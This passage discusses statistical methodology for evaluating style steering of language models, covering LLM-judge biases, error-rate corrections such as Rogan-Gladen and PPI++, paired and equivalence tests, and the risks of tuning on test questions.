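Some judges favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second. Norman and colleagues measured this bias by presenting each pair in both orders. A judge without it would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4 and GPT-5.4 within 8.3. Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away, although its reliability across repeated runs was 0.992. If an evaluator always put one steering method's answers in the position that Qwen favours, that method would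 win about 69% of comparisons against an equally good method.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict on a median of 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. An evaluator can run every forced choice in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This keeps position from favoring either answer in the totals, but pairs where the verdict changes with the order become ties, so the test needs more prompts.

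The evaluator should swap only the two steered answers and keep the unedited answer as the reference. Swapping the unedited answer with a steered one would make the judge assess what the steered answer added instead of what it lost.

### Length and authorship

Older judge models often preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. These values are surprisingly low, since chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.016 with 2,391 pairs. The result needs repeating. It also comes from a single prompt about general quality, and length could affect verdicts differently when a judge compares a concise steered answer with a long unedited one.

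Fewer recent studies test whether judges prefer their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported this preference in 2024, but in models that are now old. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan counts as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written answer A in every pair, and the order of the answers varied between runs, so a preference for its own answers could explain the result at least as well. Yagubyan partly acknowledges this in the paper's limitations section.

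Such a preference could affect steering research even when the judge isn't one of the models under test. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that trained several of the methods and then judged the results. If it gave higher scores to phrasing like its own, the comparison would favour those methods over sparse autoencoders, which had not been trained on its text. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the model under test and any model that wrote training examples or rewrites.

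Using several judges is a further safeguard, because their errors differ. Yagubyan's two judges, both from OpenAI, agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. But averaging the judges' scores doesn't correct a mistake they all make, and unusual prose might cause such mistakes. A judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. In Norman and colleagues' tables, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. It is therefore better to choose judges by testing them on retained meaning, for example on Pauli and colleagues' 500 samples.

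### How a style bias becomes a false loss of content

A judge may miss a fact in archaic English that it would recognise in plain English. None of the three audits, by Norman and colleagues, Yagubyan, and Haldar and Hockenmaier, tested judges on the same content in different styles. Yagubyan cites a 2024 study by Stureborg and colleagues in which length, formatting and bullet-point density influenced judges, but that study used old judges and wasn't about retained meaning.

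Even a moderate bias could seriously distort a steering test. Suppose an evaluator steers a model towards plain English and then towards archaic English, and 90% of the answers in each style truly preserve the content. The judge wrongly passes 15% of the failures in both styles, but it has more trouble recognising preserved content in archaic answers:

| | Plain | Archaic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that truly preserve the content | 90% | 90% |
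| Preserved answers that the judge passes | 95% | 80% |
| Failures that the judge passes | 15% | 15% |
| All answers that the judge passes | 87% | 73.5% |

The last row for the archaic style is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.735. The evaluator would report that archaic steering preserves content 13.5 percentage points less often, although there is no difference. Testing more prompts would only make the false result look more certain.

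If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening can undo the damage. Sensitivity is the share of preserved answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. If $p$ is the true share of preserved answers and $q$ is the share that the judge passes, then

$$q = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

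Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the plain answers this is (0.87 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. For the archaic answers it is also 0.585/0.65 = 0.90. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges. People label a calibration set of answers, and the evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the test answers. This assumption may not hold in a steering test, because steering deliberately changes style, and Lee and colleagues mention length and style among the factors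 that may influence judgements.

The evaluator therefore has to estimate the rates separately for each style. Using the average sensitivity of 87.5% for both would give corrected figures of 99.3% for plain answers and 80.7% for archaic ones. The false gap would grow from 13.5 points to 18.6, because the formula divides the raw gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.725.

### A correction that made the result worse

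*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this problem. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher, but both judges marked its answers much less accurately than Qwen's. The table gives the estimated difference in accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for the methods that calibrate each model separately.

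| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++ | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

Both judges ranked the wrong model higher, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Correcting their scores with error rates shared across models made the error about two to three times as large. Using separate rates for each model removed most of the bias but left intervals too wide to be useful. This correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.094 for Mistral Large on Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error.

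PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat p = \text{labelled share} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{labelled}})$$

The labelled share is the fraction of calibration answers that people marked as preserved (or as correct, in Fiedler's test). The terms in brackets are the judge's pass rates on all the answers and on the labelled ones. As the judge gets worse, the weight $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

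Fiedler advises reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and the difference between models. A small difference doesn't prove that the models can safely share a correction. In a mathematics test where the two models were almost equally accurate, the confidence interval for the difference in this measure included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 0.057 or 0.089, depending on the judge.

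### How many human labels a judge saves

An evaluator who has to collect human labels for every style might reasonably ask whether the judge is worth using at all. If the judge has scored so many answers that their sampling noise is negligible, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{p^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

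where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of preserved and failed answers in the calibration set. This comes from the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, without the term for test-set noise. In the invented example, 100 randomly chosen answers per style would include about 90 preserved ones and 10 failures. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

| Method | Plain | Archaic |
|---|---|---|
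| Human labels alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Correction formula | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2.1 | 2.7 |

For archaic answers, the correction formula doubles the uncertainty compared with using the 100 labels alone. PPI++ gives less uncertainty than the labels alone in both styles, but only slightly less for archaic answers.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction formula gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If 90% of answers keep their meaning and the judge recognises these answers and the failures equally well, it has to be right about 93% of the time for the formula to do better. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences met the condition for that task, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A judge's low cost is therefore a poor reason to skip human labels when testing an unusual style.

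Failures are also scarce in a random sample. The evaluator could estimate specificity better by deleting or changing facts in some steered answers, but planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. PPI++ needs a random sample, so planted failures can't go into its calibration set.

### Hidden pairs of unedited answers

A judge also needs its own self-similarity baseline, because a strict judge would mark content as lost even between two unedited answers. The evaluator can mix pairs of unedited answers with the steered ones, without identifying them in the prompt. The judge's pass rate on these pairs shows how much apparent loss comes from sampling noise and the judge's strictness.

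One reason to use hidden pairs is that a judge may prefer one of two answers that are about equally good. In Yagubyan's experiment, a judge's average scores for the two answers to a question typically differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, depending on the judge. Yet the judges usually picked a winner, and on many questions they did so consistently. Without a control, an evaluator could mistake such a preference for a real difference in content.

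Plain pairs don't reveal a bias against archaic English, because neither answer is archaic. The evaluator can add pairs in which the second unedited answer has been faithfully rewritten in the target style, as in the style-only control. These invented pass rates illustrate how the comparisons fit together:

| Pair that the judge compares | Judged as preserved |
|---|---|
| An unedited answer and an exact copy | 99% |
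| Two unedited answers | 80% |
| An unedited answer and a rewrite of a second one | 68% |
| An unedited answer and a steered answer | 65% |

The steered answers score 35 points below 100%, but two plain answers compared with each other also fall 20 points short. Changing only the style lowers the score by another 12 points. That leaves 3 points that might be due to steering. If the steered answers had scored 50% instead, 18 points would remain, and a claim-by-claim check of the failed pairs could show which facts the steered model tends to drop.

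## What a comparison on one test set can show

Good controls help a judge tell lost content from a change of style, but only for the prompts in the test. Evaluators usually want to know how steering will affect answers to questions that users haven't asked yet. Shen and colleagues, for example, probably scored truthfulness on only 72 of the TruthfulQA questions. Suppose temperature-zero decoding makes each model always give the same answer to the same question, and the judge makes no mistakes. Running the test again would give the same scores, but choosing a different 72 questions might change them.

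### Four answers out of 72

StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in Shakespearean style on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, 38.89% against 33.33%, amounts to 28 true and informative answers against 24. (A few scores in the paper's other tables aren't multiples of 1/72, so the size of the test remains an inference.)

Both models answered the same questions, so an exact paired test, McNemar's test, suits the comparison. It uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered well. If the methods were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour DRESS as StyliTruth, like the toss of a coin. Suppose StyliTruth gained $g$ questions that DRESS got wrong and lost $l$ that DRESS got right. When $g$ is larger than $l$, the two-sided p-value is

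$$p = 2\sum_{k=g}^{g+l}\binom{g+l}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,g+l}}$$

Here $g - l = 4$, but the paper doesn't give $g$ and $l$ separately. The table shows three possible pairs of values, with the usual intervals of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Exact p-value | Approximate 95% interval for the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.3 to 10.8 |
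| 8 | 4 | 0.39 | −3.8 to 14.9 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.54 | −7.7 to 18.8 |

Even four gains with no losses would not be significant at the 5% level. With no losses, significance requires at least six gains. Having no losses is also unlikely, because StyliTruth would have to answer correctly every question that DRESS answered correctly.

The evidence from *Dream of the Red Chamber* is much stronger. There StyliTruth scored 36 out of 72 and DRESS scored 22. That lead would be statistically significant unless StyliTruth got roughly 15 or more of DRESS's 22 correct answers wrong. StyliTruth also led in Shakespearean style on the three other models, by about 10, 7 and 8 answers. The four models presumably answered the same questions, so their results don't amount to 288 independent answers. Even so, StyliTruth probably keeps more answers true than DRESS, though how many more in Shakespearean English is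 very uncertain.

### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap is a more general way to estimate uncertainty, and it works for almost any score, including the squared distance between average answer vectors. A computer draws 72 questions at random from the original 72, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the models. Both models' answers to a question must stay together so that the comparison remains paired. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

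However, the bootstrap only resamples questions already in the test. If StyliTruth had gained four questions and lost none, no draw could contain a lost question. The bootstrap interval would run from 1.4 to 11.1 points, and the interval from the ordinary formula would also start just above zero. Both would make the lead look significant, although the exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. The exact test is safer when only a handful of answers differ.

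The problem is worst when a test finds no failures. Suppose a steered pharmacy chatbot keeps the warning in all 40 of its answers about dangerous combinations of medicines. The ordinary formula and the bootstrap both give an interval from 0% to 0% for the failure rate. But a chatbot that dropped the warning 7.2% of the time would still have a 5% chance of keeping it in all 40. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in $n$ independent prompts, the upper 95% limit is about $3/n$, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts.

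### Prompts that belong together

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, had language models rewrite texts to be, for example, harder to read or less formal. Their main test has 2,048 requests but only 64 source texts, each with 32 goals. A news story full of technical terms may be hard to simplify whatever else the user wants, so results for requests that share a text tend to be alike.

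If each text has $m$ requests and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, then $n$ requests carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 2,048 requests are worth about 500, and with $\rho = 0.5$ only about 124. Chang and colleagues used a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. It assumes that the pairs are independent. If they entered all 2,048 separately, their p-values would be too small. A bootstrap can allow for the grouping by drawing whole source texts, with all their requests, instead of single requests.

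### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

A non-significant difference between StyliTruth and DRESS would not show that DRESS keeps answers just as true. Suppose StyliTruth answered eight questions truthfully that DRESS did not, and the reverse was true for four. The difference would not be significant (p = 0.39), but the results would also be compatible with DRESS being almost 15 points worse. A smaller test would make a non-significant result even more likely, so treating it as evidence of equal truthfulness would reward evaluators for testing fewer questions.

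An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that steering changes the score by at least some margin $\Delta$, and the evaluator needs enough data to reject that assumption. Burkert and colleagues used one to compare temperature settings, and it suits steering just as well. If $d$ is the steered score minus the unedited one and SE is its standard error, the steered model passes when

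$$\frac{d + \Delta}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Delta - d}{\text{SE}} > 1.645$$

The first condition rules out a large loss, and the second rules out a large gain. Each is a one-sided test at the 5% level, and together they require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

Suppose the score is the share of required facts in an answer, the margin is 0.03, and steering appears to lower the score by 0.01. With the variances from the earlier example and one answer per prompt from each model, the result depends on the number of prompts:

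| Prompts | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant drop at 5%? | Equivalent within 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.022 | −0.047 to 0.027 | No | No |
| 400 | 0.011 | −0.028 to 0.008 | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 0.004 | −0.016 to −0.004 | Yes | Yes |

The evaluator learns very little from 100 prompts and should say so. An evaluator who tests 4,000 prompts can conclude that steering almost certainly removes some facts, but fewer than they had decided to tolerate.

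Before running the test, the evaluator can work out how many prompts to include. If steering truly makes no difference, a margin of 0.03 requires about 480 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin raises the requirement to about 1,900. If steering truly loses 0.01, the original margin requires about 770 prompts.

When an LLM judge scores the answers, the evaluator should test whether the steered answers pass about as often as faithful rewrites do (68% in the last example about judges), not whether they pass nearly 100% of the time.

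### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how much harm losing a fact would do. If answers contain four required facts on average, a margin of 0.03 allows up to 12 missing facts per 100 answers. That might be fine for a chatbot that recommends films, but it would be far too many if the missing facts were warnings about medicines. Critical facts therefore need their own test with a much smaller margin.

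Another reasonable limit is the loss caused by a method users already accept. If a company would otherwise get the style with a prompt, it could require that steering lose no more facts than the prompt does. The evaluator then needs only the condition that rules out a large loss, because nobody would object if steering lost fewer facts.

Margins are harder to set for embedding similarity because we don't know in advance how much change in meaning a difference of 0.03 represents. The fact-deletion check suggested for the style-only control can help. If deleting one fact typically lowers similarity by 0.02, a model could drop two facts from every answer and still pass with a margin of 0.05.

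Evaluators should write down the margin before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick one slightly wider than the interval. They also shouldn't derive it from the standard error, because the margin would then be wider for a noisier test.

### Tuning on the test questions

Most steering methods have a strength setting, and researchers usually try several values. If they choose the best one on the same prompts used for the final score, part of its apparent advantage will be luck. Suppose 14 settings are equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of their measured scores will exceed the true score by 1.7 standard errors on average. On a 72-question test with a true score of one third, that is about 9 points, more than StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in Shakespearean style. The real inflation is usually smaller, because settings tested on the same questions share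 much of their error.

Bao and colleagues measured the effect on AxBench. They calculated two versions of the overall score for older steering vectors that need a separate strength for each concept. For what they call the fair score, they randomly split each concept's ten test instructions in half, chose the strength using one half and scored the other. For the oracle score, they chose the strength using all ten.

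| Model | How the vector was trained | Fair score | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | On preferences between answers | 0.877 | 1.022 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | On example answers | 0.798 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | On preferences between answers | 0.947 | 1.138 |

The oracle scores are 17% to 20% higher than the fair scores, enough to change a conclusion. Bao and colleagues' own method learns the strength during training and adds the vector only at four tokens of the prompt. Its best version scored 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B. The older vector had a fair score of 0.947 and an oracle score of 1.138, so it would have come out ahead if the comparison had allowed tuning on the test instructions.

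Luck doesn't explain the whole gap. Five instructions are very few for choosing a strength, so some of the fair scores are probably lower than they would be with a larger tuning set. The fair score also depends on the split, and for Gemma2-9B it can range from 0.831 to 0.906. Learning the strength during training gave the same kind of vector a score of 0.886. That is slightly above the average fair score of 0.877 and slightly below the 0.892 in earlier published work, so the data don't support a ranking.

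Shen and colleagues appear to have chosen at least one setting using their test questions. They tried several numbers of directions in each attention head and found that 64 worked best. Their scores for 64 directions in the *Dream* style are identical to those in their main comparison. This choice hardly affected truthfulness, since 16 directions gave 35 correct answers and 64 gave 36. But they don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the steering strengths, and that choice could matter more.

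The simplest remedy is to keep separate prompts for tuning. If prompts are scarce, the evaluator can tune on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. The evaluator should also try the same number of settings for every method, because a method tried with 50 settings has more chances to score well by luck than one tried with five.

### Comparing methods at the same style strength

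A steering method can preserve content by changing very little. In the *Dream* comparison, only 8% of LM Steer's answers were in the target style, and Shen and colleagues attribute its high truthfulness to this weak steering.

Chang and colleagues measure intended and unintended changes together. They describe each text by four numbers between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. In this space, the original text is at $z_0$, the user's requested position is $z^*$, and the rewrite is at $\hat z$. The distance from $\hat z$ to $z^*$ is the steering error, which has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance from $z_0$ to $z^*$. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the error perpendicular to that direction, divided by the distance from $z_0$ to $\hat z$.

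For example, suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and equally formal, but the rewrite is 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The model made most of the requested change in reading difficulty, but it changed formality more than difficulty.

Such side effects were common. Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, and Chang and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated but had only slightly fewer side effects. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, its median steering error was 0.404. The error was 0.535 when they asked for opposite directions, such as harder but less formal. They steered with prompts rather than vectors. None of the four numbers measures meaning, but the same method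 could include a content score as a fifth number that should stay fixed.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three different rewards, using only reading difficulty and formality. These are the average scores for the original model and two of the trained ones:

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects (orthogonality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
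| Rewarded only for avoiding side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for a low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A model that returned the text unchanged would score 1 for miscalibration and have no side effects. The original model was close to this on average, and it copied the text exactly in 135 of 1,024 cases. Training it to avoid side effects almost eliminated them but made it worse at making the requested change. The model trained on steering error had slightly more side effects than the original, but it was clearly the best of the three because it made most of the requested change.

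Evaluators can avoid rewarding inaction by testing each method at several strengths and plotting content preservation against style strength. Here are invented results for two methods:

| Method and setting | Answers in the target style | Required facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 40% | 92% |
| A, medium | 70% | 86% |
| A, strong | 90% | 70% |
| B, weak | 60% | 90% |
| B, medium | 80% | 84% |
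| B, strong | 95% | 78% |

Testing only A's weak setting and B's medium one would show A preserving more content, by 92% to 84%, but with fewer answers in style. A straight line between A's medium and strong settings suggests that A would keep only about 78% of the facts when 80% of its answers are in style, about six points fewer than B at the same style strength. The true curve may not be straight, so the evaluator should use separate prompts to find the setting of A that reaches 80%, then test that setting directly.

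The style measure must also distinguish mild from strong styling. DRESS and ITI tied at 99.5% on Shakespearean style, but a classifier could count an answer with a single "doth" as Shakespearean, just as it would an answer in full verse. Graded scores from people or a judge would allow the methods to be matched more closely on style strength.

Steering strength is a poor basis for matching methods. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) shows this for steered summaries. At the same strength, steering with a prompt that asked for the target property damaged quality more than steering alone, but it also had a much stronger effect. On Gemma 12B, steering with the prompt shifted average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Steering with the prompt generally gave the best balance between control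 and quality.

Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the steering vector at tokens where the model's internal state already matched the target. This reduced both the damage to quality and the steering effect. They consider the method promising, but lowering the strength of ordinary steering would also reduce both. Finding out whether skipping tokens is better would require comparing the two methods at settings that produce the same steering effect.

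### Other tasks and other styles

A confidence interval applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. An evaluator could measure content preservation very precisely on 4,000 lines of Shakespearean dialogue and still know little about how well the model preserves meaning when it answers questions about refunds. To find out, they would need to add customer questions rather than more dialogue, and a few hundred would help.

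Bao and colleagues' results show how much a second test can reveal. On AxBench with Qwen2.5-32B, a vector added at every token scored 0.919, and one added at four tokens of the prompt scored 1.049. They then gave the steered models arithmetic word problems:

| Qwen2.5-32B | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 97.0% |
| With a prompt asking for the concept | 93.4% |
| With a vector at four tokens | 78.2% |
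| With a vector at every token | 6.6% |

The two vectors differed only moderately on AxBench, but with one of them the model could no longer solve these problems. Both vectors were for concepts, and steering toward a concept may interfere with arithmetic more than steering toward a style would. Even so, someone who steers a chatbot's style should test the steered model on some questions with exact answers.

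Braun and colleagues tested a wider range of models and texts. They steered 13 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For most settings they used 250 articles. They steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity at strengths from −5 to 5. Quality fell substantially in all the models at strengths beyond 2, but it fell less in the larger ones.

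As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that fitted the requested property, such as happy events when steered towards positive sentiment, and then repeated words associated with that property. Steering sentiment led to more invented facts than steering readability, which is consistent with the earlier doubts about whether sentiment is a style. The main quality scores compared each summary with a reference, using shared words and BERTScore, so they may partly reflect changes in style.

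One of Braun and colleagues' readability examples changes the meaning in a way the paper doesn't mention. The neutral summary reports a warning that the US is five days from causing an economic disaster unless it raises its debt limit. In the complex-language version, produced with both steering and a prompt, the US "is precipitating a global economic calamity". This version drops the condition and the five days, and turns the warning into a statement of fact. Braun and colleagues present the example as keeping the core narrative.

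Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested far more styles, with vectors for 36 writing preferences, from a formal tone to rhyme, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each vector they chose the layer and strength that gave the strongest style on five short questions while keeping the average coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then used the vectors for 125 summaries and 100 emails.

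Preferences such as bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions worked well on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the least effective on both. Other results depended on the model, with emoji working well on Qwen and onomatopoeia on Llama. A study of one or two styles, such as the DRESS study, can't show how well a method will work on other styles.

Many vectors also had a weaker effect in the summaries and emails than on the short questions, although tweet style became stronger. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering doesn't transfer reliably between tasks. This is probably right, but the drop could also have other causes. They chose settings that had done well on five questions, so some decline on new prompts was likely. They also used a different judge and rating scale for the new tasks. And they paired each preference with only one kind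 of document, such as film reviews, so a preference may have transferred badly just because the documents didn't suit it. The coherence score doesn't compare the output with its source, so it can't show whether the summaries and emails kept the right facts.

Even within one task, an average can hide large differences between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour, such as whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, Braun made a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun measured the score of the token for the target behaviour minus the score of the other answer's token, with and without steering. Braun calls a question "anti-steerable" if steering reduces this difference, moving the model away from the target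 behaviour.

Steering often worked on average but was unreliable for many of the behaviours. It was more reliable when the individual training examples, each a pair of opposite answers, gave similar directions inside the model. Researchers could check this similarity for a style vector before generating any text, but the check would only help predict whether the style will appear, not whether the content will stay the same.

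The share of prompts that get worse is just as useful for content. An average loss of two points could mean that every answer loses about two points, or that 5% of prompts lose 40 points and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, a company could turn steering off for those prompts, if it can identify them. Braun's measure has no sampling noise because it comes directly from token scores, but sampled answers vary, so some prompts will score worst by chance. The evaluator should generate new answers to those prompts before concluding that steering harms them.
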